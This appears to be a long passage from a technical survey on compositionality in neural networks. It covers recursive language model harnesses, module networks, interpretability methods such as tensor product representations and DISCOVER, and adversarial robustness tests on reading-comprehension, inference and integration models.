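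Zhang and colleagues propose changing the harness, the program around a language model that controls its input and carries out its actions. Most harnesses put a task's whole history into the model's input, which becomes longer and more unusual as the work goes on. A Recursive Language Model (RLM) keeps the long document outside the input, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, calls a fresh copy of the model on each piece, and combines the answers. Each call then gets a short input of a familiar kind, even if the task as a whole is new. Zhang and colleagues call such a task *locally in-distribution*. Prompting by decomposition on SCAN and CFQ relied on the same idea, but people wrote the examples of how to divide a problem, whereas an RLM learns to divide it through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

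The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training texts had up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two hidden items to find, while the test texts had up to four million tokens and eight items. The model on its own often earned more reward than the RLM on the short tasks, but it lost much of that reward on the long ones. The RLM learned more slowly, but its results on the long tasks closely followed its results on the short ones. MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, says that a conventional model trained to find two items fails at eight.

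The RLM also did best when the subject changed and the structure stayed the same. For instance, after training to find texts in a similar writing style, it had to find similar mathematics problems. All the systems trained on the same tasks in both experiments, so the better transfer amounts to needing less data.

The saving did not extend to tasks with a different structure. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on eight harder benchmarks, which involve searching, ranking and reasoning over long documents.

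| System | Average score, Qwen3-30B | Average score, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, reward training on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reward training on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM, trained on worked examples of artificial tasks | – | 58.5 |

With the weaker model, the RLM did worse than the model alone until it had further training, so a harness can only combine abilities that the model already has. Training the stronger model on the short tasks added only 2.4 points. The larger gains came from artificial tasks with the same solution as the real ones but different content. Some of these tasks replaced calls to other copies of the model with ready-made answers, so training takes much less compute. About 9,500 worked examples raised the average from 46.1 to 58.5.

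This last gain is less clearly a saving in data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the artificial tasks after studying public examples of each benchmark, and proposed a program for solving each one. A stronger model had therefore already found the right parts, which is the harder of the two conditions in the counting argument. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure how many ordinary examples the model would have needed to reach the same score.

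They then tested whether the model could combine the new skills with each other. They picked 87 problems the trained model could solve and chained them in sets of four, so that each answer unlocked the next problem. The model solved all four in 55.2% of the chains, usually by working through them in one long session. After further training to solve one problem and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system, it solved 77.5% of the chains. Telling the model to do this without the further training lowered the figure to 47.2%, so it had to learn this way of dividing the work from examples.

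A strategy that carries over easily might also carry over to tasks where it is wrong. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, tested for this and found that a model trained in the RLM never combined partial answers wrongly more often than the untrained model did. The one result that looked like evidence of harm changed size with the random seed. Hurley also mentions that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the beneficial transfer with a much smaller model of four billion weights.

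## Compositional structure and interpretability

When a language model divides a long task by writing code, people can read the code and check the answer to each piece. Many researchers expect the same benefit from composable parts in general, so they claim that models built from them are easier to explain. A separate claim is that researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it composes at all. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a model designed with readable parts could still handle new combinations badly, and a network not designed to be readable could combine its parts by rule.

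### Networks assembled from named modules

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a system from readable parts to answer questions about pictures. Each part, called a module, is a small neural network with one job. Most modules pass on a heatmap marking the regions of the picture that matter.

| Module | Input | Output | Example |
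|---|---|---|---|
| attend | Picture | Heatmap | attend[red] marks red things |
| re-attend | Heatmap | Heatmap | re-attend[above] moves the marked region upwards |
| combine | Two heatmaps | Heatmap | combine[and] keeps the overlap |
| classify | Picture and heatmap | Label | classify[color] names the colour of the marked region |
| measure | Heatmap | Label | measure[is] answers whether anything is marked |

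A standard grammar parser analyses each question, and fixed rules turn the analysis into a layout of modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the layout is

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle]))).

To check whether there is a red shape above a circle, one module produces a heatmap of the red shapes and another produces a heatmap of the circles. The re-attend module shifts the second heatmap to cover the area above the circles, the combine module keeps only what is in both heatmaps, and the measure module outputs "yes" if anything is left. Every question about circles uses the same attend[circle] module, so the system builds a new network for each question from parts it has already trained. On complex questions about abstract shapes, it beat competing systems by up to 25 percentage points.

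Anyone can follow the steps in the heatmaps, but Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together on questions and final answers, so nothing directly taught attend[red] to find red things. The heatmaps also leave out one route to the answer, because the model combines the modules' answer with a prediction from a recurrent network that takes only the question as input. Andreas and colleagues included this network partly because "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear whatever the picture shows.

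### A general theory of readable parts

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, give a general account of what makes a model interpretable (XAI means explainable AI). They draw a model as a diagram in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry information between them. The diagram gives only the structure, and a separate mapping assigns each box an actual process, such as a neural network or a probability table, while preserving how the boxes connect. Montague's definition of a compositional language has the same form, with syntax in place of the diagram and meanings in place of the processes.

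One can draw almost any model this way, including a Transformer, so a diagram alone explains little. A model also needs an interpretation that links its parts to concepts people understand. Tull and colleagues distinguish an abstract interpretation, such as "this wire carries brightness", from a concrete one, such as "0 means dark and 1 means bright". The internal parts of a Transformer usually have neither. Tull and colleagues call a model *compositionally interpretable* if it has a rich structure of interpreted parts that people can recombine. Their examples include causal models, whose wires stand for causes and effects.

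Such models allow three kinds of explanation. If no path of wires leads from an input to an output, the input cannot affect the output. A bank could use this to show that a loan decision did not depend on the applicant's religion. One can also replace part of the diagram and work out what the model would then do. Finally, if the parts obey known equations, one can rewrite the diagram step by step to prove something about its output. For instance, if filtering for black things and filtering for large things give the same result in either order, the model must give the same output for "large black dogs" and "black large dogs".

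These explanations depend on the interpretation being correct. A proof about a box labelled "find dogs" is of little use if the box does something else. Tull and colleagues also leave open how a model could learn this sort of structure from data, and module networks had trouble with learning.

### Modules that do not do their jobs

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names describe. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", about a pair of photographs, the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the totals. The network correctly answered "false", but its find[dogs] module had missed one of the dogs because it was doing some of the filtering for black dogs that a separate module was meant to do.

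People marked the regions that each module should have selected in 536 such examples. Subramanian and colleagues then calculated an F1 score, which is high only if a module finds most of the right regions and few wrong ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the system could choose only among regions that an object detector had proposed.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Match between modules and their names (F1) |
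|---|---|---|
| Transformer without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules, counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules, counter that also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words and pretrained modules | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counter was almost as accurate as the Transformer, but its modules hardly performed their intended functions. The counter had access to the picture's features, so it could learn to find and filter objects by itself. A counter that receives only the earlier modules' output forces the network to do more of the finding and filtering in those modules.

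Information also leaked through the word vectors. A Transformer's vector for "car" in "red car" may already encode "red", so the module that finds cars may find only red ones, leaving nothing for the filter to remove. In one example, find[llamas] picked out no llamas, presumably because the word's vector also encoded "eating" and no llama in the picture was eating. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by hiding the other words when they computed each vector. They also trained the find and filter modules on labelled regions beforehand. Together these changes raised the score to 0.47, still only about half of the possible score, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the flexible counter.

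Modules that perform their intended functions should arguably also recombine better, but the evidence is mixed. On the photographs, the network whose modules matched their names worst tended to generalise best to longer programs and new combinations of modules. On questions about text, a network trained on "maximum" and "greater than" was tested on "minimum" and "less than". Training the modules to produce the correct intermediate outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. This extra training also gave the network more information about the task, so modules that work as intended may not fully explain the improvement.

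### Checklists that do not decide the answer

When language models write a checklist or a plan before answering, they produce readable parts of their own. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on this text, using tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from it. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, each worth some points, and then gives the total. The researchers changed an item and asked the model for the total again. Because the rule was fixed, only one new total was correct.

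Across twelve models, the final answer often matched the model's own checklist, query or trace before that text was edited. The share of answers that matched both the original and the edited version was roughly 20 percentage points lower on three of the four tasks, and about 7 points lower on the fourth. The largest drop was in the largest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, on a task that asks for the output of a short computer program. Its answer matched its own trace of the program's steps 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. A capable model can work out the output directly from the program, with little need for the trace. Ignoring a false trace may be sensible, but it means the trace does not reliably explain how the model reached its answer.

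Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is a problem for a doctor who corrects a diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to change. Firmer instructions helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed its checklist to an external program that computed the answer, and training the model to follow edited checklists also helped. Somov and colleagues used open-weight models that are no longer the strongest available, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

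Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that models that act in the world should have meaningful checkpoints that people can inspect and change before the model commits to an action. On this view, an explanation given afterwards is too late if the action is irreversible. The checklist experiment adds the condition that the rest of the computation must not be able to bypass the checkpoint. An external program that sees only the checklist meets this condition, but a language model that also sees the original question may not.

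### Binding words to their roles

Most neural networks have no named modules, so whether they compose depends on how their internal vectors represent structure. Test scores cannot settle this, for the reasons Vegner and colleagues gave, and studying the vectors requires a hypothesis about how a vector could represent the structure of a sentence.

Adding up the vectors for the words in a sentence doesn't capture its structure, because addition ignores order. If "John" is (1, 2) and "Mary" is (3, 1), they add up to (4, 3) in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Adding the vector for "loves" then gives both sentences the same vector. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of recording which word fills which position the *binding problem*.

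Tensor product representations, which Smolensky introduced in 1987, solve it by multiplying before adding. Each word is a *filler* and has a vector f, and each position is a *role* and has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of f times the j-th number of r. The representation of the whole is the sum of these grids:

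T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Suppose the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| Step | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ⊗ (1, 0) | John: rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) | Mary: rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Object ⊗ (1, 1) | Mary: rows (3, 3) and (1, 1) | John: rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Sum | Rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) | Rows (4, 1) and (3, 2) |

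The two sums differ, so the representation distinguishes the sentences. To recover the subject, we need an *unbinding vector* whose dot product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. The vector (1, −1) works, since (1, −1)·(1, 0) = 1 and (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. Its dot products with the rows of the first sum are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for John. With the second sum they are 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, which gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary. The object's unbinding vector is (0, 1), which recovers Mary from the first sum and John from the second.

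Unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional vectors allow only two independent roles, so adding a role for the verb would require a third dimension. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding becomes approximate but can still be accurate.

This scheme answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks that have unrelated units for John as the lover and John as the loved. It uses the same vector for John in every role, and a new name needs only one new vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) proposes that neural networks' internal states have this form in general, and uses the idea to explain why several existing interpretability methods work.

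### DISCOVER

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary trained networks have this structure although nobody built it in. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles, such as "first letter, second letter" or "subject, verb, object". A program then learns filler vectors, role vectors and a final transformation (W and b) that make the formula

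W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

match the network's own vectors as closely as possible. The transformation allows for the fact that a network may stretch or rotate the structure until no reader could recognise it in the numbers. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The formula could easily fail, because it requires equalities that a neural network need not satisfy. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for the letters Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

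McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. A formula whose roles count positions from both ends kept the average accuracy above 97% in all twelve combinations of design and task. A formula with a single role for all letters, which ignores order, did badly on these networks but well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. This is a good check on the method, because it found order only in networks whose task required it.

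They then studied the vectors that seven language models compute for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate small network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the network reconstructed the sentence perfectly from both the model's own vector and the formula's. For more complex sentences, roles based on word position worked much better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop's vector seems mainly to encode word order.

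The formula's vectors gave more accurate reconstructions than the model's own vectors, with 96% correct versus 71% in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure with some noise, which the formula removes. But the formula receives the words and their roles directly, so it could restore details that the model's vector had nearly lost.

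A separate network did the reading in that experiment, so the result does not show that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the changing part of the input with vectors computed from the formula. With roles suited to each task, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

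They also edited the model's vectors. To replace a word, they subtracted the formula's term for the old word in its role and added the term for the new word in that role. To move a word, they subtracted its term for the old role and added its term for the new one. Soulos and others had introduced this kind of edit in 2020, on recurrent networks trained on SCAN.

| Edit to GPT-OSS-20b's internal states | Outputs that changed as predicted (%) |
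|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a computer program | 95.0 |
| Move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" | 98.0 |
| Move a phrase like "near the gardener" from the object to the subject | 89.2 |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3 |

Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed, so the successful edits probably did not work only by shifting word positions.

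The average of 90.3% also bears on the long-running dispute over whether a successful network merely implements a symbolic system. McCoy and colleagues think networks approximate symbolic systems without matching them exactly. But an occasional failure could also mean that the formula describes the model's structure imperfectly, so the figure alone does not settle the dispute.

The method has other limits. The researchers had to supply the roles themselves, and they chose tasks that a short symbolic program could solve perfectly. Ordinary conversation has no such obvious list of roles. Analysing this one model took more than 3,000 GPU hours. The formula describes the finished vectors, not how the network produces them.

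### Homomorphism error

DISCOVER asks whether a particular formula fits. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measure something looser, which is how well the state for a whole expression can be predicted from the states for its parts. If Φ(e) is the network's internal vector for an expression e, and ★ is a combining operation that a program learns from examples, then

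homomorphism error = average distance between Φ(e₁ combined with e₂) and Φ(e₁) ★ Φ(e₂).

An error of zero would mean that the internal states satisfy the equation in Montague's definition of compositionality. An and Du use one version for modifiers such as "twice" and another for two commands joined by a word such as "then".

They trained small Transformers on commands like SCAN's with up to two verbs, and tested them on commands with five to twelve. They then inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. As the number of inserted words rose, the modifier error grew from about 0.002 to 0.012 and test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages at each noise level explained 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

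This is weaker support for the measure than the 73% makes it seem, because accuracy varied by only about five points across the whole range. The added noise could also have raised the error and lowered accuracy separately. When An and Du varied the number of layers from one to ten, neither error nor accuracy changed much, so that experiment could not test the relationship.

They also trained networks with a penalty for high modifier error. The error fell (p = 0.0001) and accuracy on the longer commands rose (p = 0.023), which is better evidence that the two are connected. But the penalty can change a network in many ways, so the lower error may not be what raised accuracy.

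An and Du's definition of the combined state is a bigger problem. They take the vector for "jump twice" to be the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice" in that command. During the penalised training, the learned operation receives both vectors, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, even if the network had not learned what "twice" does.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, explain why a measure like this must restrict the combining operation. If any function counts, even an idiom is compositional, since some function maps "kicked the bucket" to "died". Their definition, which Xu and colleagues adapted for their test, gives a high score only if the function is simple compared with the variety of states it produces. An and Du average their results over three kinds of operation, from a linear map to a small neural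 network, but do not account for the operation's simplicity.

### Adjectives and nouns, inside and out

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' outputs with their internal states on the same phrases. They used three tasks:

- Does a sentence still hold without its adjective? A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
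- Does the adjective carry over to a broader category? A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- Is the thing named by a compound a kind of the thing named by its last part? A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

The tests covered a basic version, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger version of each of four model families, all from 2023 or 2024. Scores on the first task ranged from 12.6 to 78.5, and instruction training cut the score of one Llama 2 model from 78.0 to 18.0. On the second task, every model scored between 33 and 43.

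For the first two tasks, Dhar and colleagues also used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal vectors. For the third, they measured how similar the words' vectors were. The results were above chance across models and layers, and on the first two tasks they were usually strongest in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not reliably turn it into correct answers.

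The output scores may partly reflect how the models respond to the prompts. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the second task, and three scored exactly 78.49 on the first. The most likely explanation is that these models gave the same answer to every question. If so, the low scores are weak evidence of what the models could do with the information. The probes have a different weakness, because they are trained on labelled examples and may pick up patterns that the models themselves never use.

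### Structure that can be read and structure that is used

A successful probe shows only that information is present in a vector. Vegner and colleagues cite Ravichander and others, who found in 2021 that probes can recover properties that were only random noise in the data and irrelevant to the task. To find out whether a model uses some piece of structure, researchers have to change that structure and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

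Dhar and colleagues made no such change, and say that their results do not establish a causal link. They suggest *activation patching*, which means copying part of the internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, one could run a model on "the clever thief was arrested" and on "the alleged thief was arrested", then copy the adjective's state from the second run into the first, in the layers where the probe does best. If the model then stops concluding that a thief was arrested, the copied state affects its answer. This method also copies everything else in that state, so an edit that changes only the predicted component would give stronger evidence. A control edit of the same size that should have no effect would also strengthen the evidence.

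Of the main studies described here, only McCoy and colleagues' edited internal states in a running model. Edits that ignored sentence structure mostly failed, which serves as a partial control. Somov and colleagues edited the text a model had written, which shows whether the model relies on that text. An and Du changed the training, which can show that a training method works but not which internal states the finished network relies on. Subramanian and colleagues compared modules' outputs with human labels and changed the modules' design, but did not edit the outputs to see whether the final answer changed accordingly.

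Even structure that a model uses may not extend to combinations absent from its training. McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings from DISCOVER, such as the letter C in third place. In nearly every case, the formula still predicted the corresponding vectors better than it could have if the network stored each pairing separately. But the network had been trained on those pairings, so a network might develop orderly states only for combinations in its training data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older system in which king − man + woman comes close to queen. It stores one vector for each word, so if "queen" never occurred in the training text, nothing would make its vector fit the pattern.

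He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found something similar in small Transformers that answer two-step questions. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, a network has to say when Barack's wife was born. They decoded the networks' middle layers to see whether "Michelle" appeared there as an intermediate step. The decoding found no such step in some networks that answered unseen questions accurately, though it might have missed a step encoded in another form.

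Other networks did show the intermediate step. After He and colleagues taught them 2,000 new facts, these networks could often use a new fact in the first half of a question. They failed when the second half needed a new fact, even when their middle layers contained the right intermediate name. To handle such questions reliably, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts.

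## Compositional failure and adversarial examples

A network that mishandles some combinations of familiar parts will give wrong answers to some ordinary inputs, and anyone who finds those inputs can use them to make it fail. Some researchers therefore expect models that compose well to be harder to fool.

### The argument

"It was the spy who helped the poet" means the same as "The spy helped the poet", while "The poet helped the spy" uses the same words to mean something else. A model that relies on word overlap or familiar phrases can change its answer when only the wording has changed, or keep its answer when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call the first error *oversensitivity* and the second *overstability*. A model that worked out who helped whom from the structure of each sentence should avoid both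 errors.

The argument works better for overstability. If a model computes meaning from the arrangement of the words, swapping the spy and the poet has to change the result. But sentences built from different parts can have the same meaning. "Ann sold Bill a car" and "Bill bought a car from Ann" describe one event, yet composition alone gives an event of selling and an event of buying. Recognising that they match also requires knowing how selling relates to buying. A compositional model without this kind of knowledge could therefore still treat a harmless rewording as a change of meaning.

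### Distracting sentences and swapped words

Jia and Liang tested overstability with SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in its paragraph. Their method, AddSent, ends the paragraph with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it.

A program first alters the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The program then picks a fake answer of a suitable type, such as "Central Park", and uses a set of about 50 hand-written rules to combine it with the altered question into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar,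 and others discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer, leaving up to five versions. AddSent uses the version that makes the model's answer worst, while a milder method, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

The scores are F1 scores, which here measure the overlap between the words of the given answer and those of the correct one.

| Paragraph | Average of 16 models | People |
|---|---|---|
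| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With a randomly chosen distracting sentence | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the most damaging distracting sentence | 36.4 | 79.5 |

People's scores also fell with AddSent, but Jia and Liang attribute much of the drop to its design. AddSent counts only the worst answer, so if five groups of people answered the same question, ordinary mistakes would be enough to lower the score. When the added sentence was chosen at random instead, people lost only 3.4 points.

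Not all of these are failures of composition. To reject the sentence about television, a reader only needs to notice that NBC is not ABC, which takes attention to words rather than structure. Jia and Liang also lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 46.1 by adding ten common English words, which a program had chosen by trial and error to mislead each model. The words were unconnected, so there was no structure to misread. The experiment shows that the models were easy to distract, but a lack of composition is only one possible reason.

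Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, separated structure from vocabulary more cleanly. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They built 971 pairs by swapping the subject and object of a sentence, as in "A woman is chasing a dog" and "A dog is chasing a woman". Most of these pairs count as contradictions. In another 1,783 pairs, they added the same adjective to a different noun in each sentence, as in "A tall man greets a woman" and "A man greets a tall woman". These are mostly neutral.

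The two sentences in each pair contain the same words, so a model that ignores structure treats them as identical and should answer "entailment". All seven networks that Nie and colleagues tested, which varied in design, gave that answer for 85–100% of the swapped pairs.

| Network | Ordinary test (%) | Swapped subject and object (%) | Moved adjective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares words, ignoring order | 85.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
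| Recurrent | 88.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Recurrent, following each sentence's grammatical tree | 88.1 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Convolutional, comparing phrases | 88.1 | 4.5 | 44.6 |
| People | 88.3 | 84 | 88 |

The network that follows the grammatical tree is a problem for the argument, because it builds its representation of a sentence phrase by phrase, much as a compositional model should, yet it got fewer than one swapped pair in twenty right. So a network can have the means to use structure without learning to use it. The training data did little to encourage the use of structure, since a recurrent network trained on sentences with shuffled words scored 86.8% on the ordinary test, only 1.4 points below the same network trained on normal sentences.

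Nie and colleagues then looked for ordinary test items on which structure matters. They trained a simple classifier that uses only which words occur, and kept the 999 pairs for which it assigned a wrong answer a probability of at least 70%. On these pairs the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 55.3%, while people's fell from 88.3% to 80.8%. The version that follows the grammatical tree scored 57.5%, so following the tree helped a little on natural sentences.

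All of these networks are far weaker than current models. Newer evidence, which comes from related tests rather than repeats of these two, suggests that overstability had become less severe by 2025 but had not disappeared. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which language models acted as teachers, students and graders. To test the graders, the organisers replaced a question with a different one but kept the same answer, which should have sharply lowered the rating.

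| Grader | Average rating, original question | Average rating, replaced question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 82.9 | 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (OpenAI) | 65.5 | 26.4 |

Jia and Liang's explanation for their models probably applies here too. An answer about the right topic looks like an answer to the question, even when it answers a different question. Gemma's average rating fell further, to 32.9, when the organisers shuffled the answer's words or replaced it with unrelated material. All three models are small, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

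*Trick or Neat* (2025) covers both kinds of mistake. It tests whether language models can tell if a sentence is ambiguous, then makes small edits, some of which change the right answer. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two readings, while "I saw the man with the beard" has one, though they differ by a single word. The models struggled to judge ambiguous sentences correctly. Judging ambiguity is harder than detecting a swap because the model has to find every way of combining the words, not only the most likely one.

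### A Transformer designed to compose

If composition protects against distracting sentences, a network built to compose should resist them better than an otherwise similar one. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Equipping Transformer with the Ability of Systematic Compositionality* by modifying BERT, a Transformer that Google pretrained mainly by hiding words in text and training the network to fill them in.

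The compositionality-aware Transformer (CAT) adds two steps to each layer. The first compares the vector that an ordinary Transformer layer produces for a word with each vector in a fixed list, called a codebook, and gives each entry a score. It sets negative scores to zero, which removes most irrelevant entries, and adds up the rest in proportion to their scores to form a second, "composed" vector for the word. The second step uses attention to mix the composed vector with the original one and passes the mixture to the next layer.

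The entries in the last layer's codebook stand for *sememes*, which some linguists regard as the smallest units of meaning. For example, "wife" consists of the sememes *family*, *spouse* and *female*. Huang and colleagues took 3,152 sememes from an existing dictionary and added two kinds of training to BERT's own. One penalises the network for picking the wrong sememes for a word. The other trains the composed vector to stay close to the original and to work for BERT's usual training tasks, and penalises useful information in the difference between the two vectors.

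Huang and colleagues then trained CAT and three ordinary Transformers on SQuAD and tested them on paragraphs with distracting sentences. CAT scored 3.09 points higher than BERT and 1.26 points higher than the best of the three. The composed vector alone worked even better than the mixture. The size of the gain varied on other tests.

| Test | BERT | CAT, mixed vector | CAT, composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
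| Spotting sentences whose meaning changes when words swap places (accuracy, %) | 88.2 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Matching people's ratings of how similar two phrases are (correlation × 100) | 19.5 | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| The same, for pairs such as "water body" and "body water" | 1.6 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Standard language-understanding tasks (average score) | 76.1 | 76.2 | 73.5 |

Even the BERT baseline spotted 88% of the swapped sentences after training on similar pairs. This is another sign that the near-zero scores on swaps in 2018 did not reflect a fixed limit of neural networks.

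The gain on distracting sentences is weak evidence for the argument, mainly because CAT builds the meaning of a word out of sememes, whereas the argument concerns building the meaning of a sentence out of words. Adding up codebook entries also ignores order, so this step doesn't record who did what to whom, a problem tensor product representations were designed to solve. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to the codebook filtering out irrelevant information. This is a reasonable guess, but filtering out information is different from combining words according to grammatical rules.

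CAT also has components that BERT lacks and trained on extra data from the sememe dictionary, and either could help even if composition did not. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of a three-point difference is chance. All the networks had only four layers and read at most 128 tokens at a time. Many SQuAD paragraphs are longer than that, and the distracting sentence comes at the end, so the networks may never have read some of the distractions unless the researchers split the paragraphs.

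Another finding counts against the broader hope that composition brings several benefits at once. Huang and colleagues varied the share of training data from 10% to 90% on two film review datasets and found no consistent improvement in sample efficiency. With limited data, CAT outperformed BERT on only one of the datasets. They suggest that a network still needs many examples to learn how to combine the codebook entries for a new task.

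### Robustness and composition in one model

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) looked for several kinds of failure in a single network. Guillaume Lample and François Charton had trained it in 2019 to integrate functions, such as turning x² into x³/3. It solved 95.6% to 99.6% of the problems in three test sets, where a problem counted as solved if any of the network's ten best answers was right. Integration suits this kind of study because a program can check any answer by differentiating it.

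Welleck and colleagues tested robustness by making small changes to integration problems. When they took a function that the network could integrate and multiplied it by a random whole number from 1 to 100, the network's top answer was wrong 16.3% of the time. It was also wrong on 45.5% of problems of the form *k*x⁴², where *k* is a number in the same range. For example, the network integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴² instead of 88x⁴³/43.

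In one test of composition, researchers took functions that a neural network integrated correctly on their own and asked it for the integral of their sum, which by the rules of calculus is the sum of the separate integrals. The network could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴, but for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it answered x²⁰⁵/205.

| Functions added together | Top answer wrong (%) | All of the 50 best answers wrong (%) |
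|---|---|---|
| Two powers of x | 84.9 | 70.8 |
| Four powers of x | 99.8 | 86.2 |
| Two simple functions with coefficients, such as 14 cos(58x) | 29.2 | 8.6 |
| Four simple functions with coefficients | 60.0 | 23.1 |
| Two ordinary problems held out from training | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Four ordinary problems held out from training | 79.2 | 52.5 |

The ordinary problems were short enough for their sums to stay within the lengths seen in training, so unfamiliar length cannot explain their failures.

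Welleck and colleagues wrote a program that automatically searches for integration problems that a neural network gets wrong. It starts from a few problems, alters them at random, keeps the altered versions that the network gets wrong and uses a varied selection of these as the next starting points. It found that the network could integrate 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22. For the constant −33, whose integral is −33x, the network gave x² + x − (x + 16)², which simplifies to −31x − 256.

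Composition and robustness are closely connected here. A network that applied the sum rule could not fail in the way the table describes, because it would build its answer to a sum from answers it already gets right. If the network does not apply the rule, an attacker can find failures without a clever search, by adding two problems that the network solves. Moving a constant outside an integral is also a rule of composition, so the first robustness test is partly a test of composition, and it is unsurprising that the network did badly on both kinds of test.

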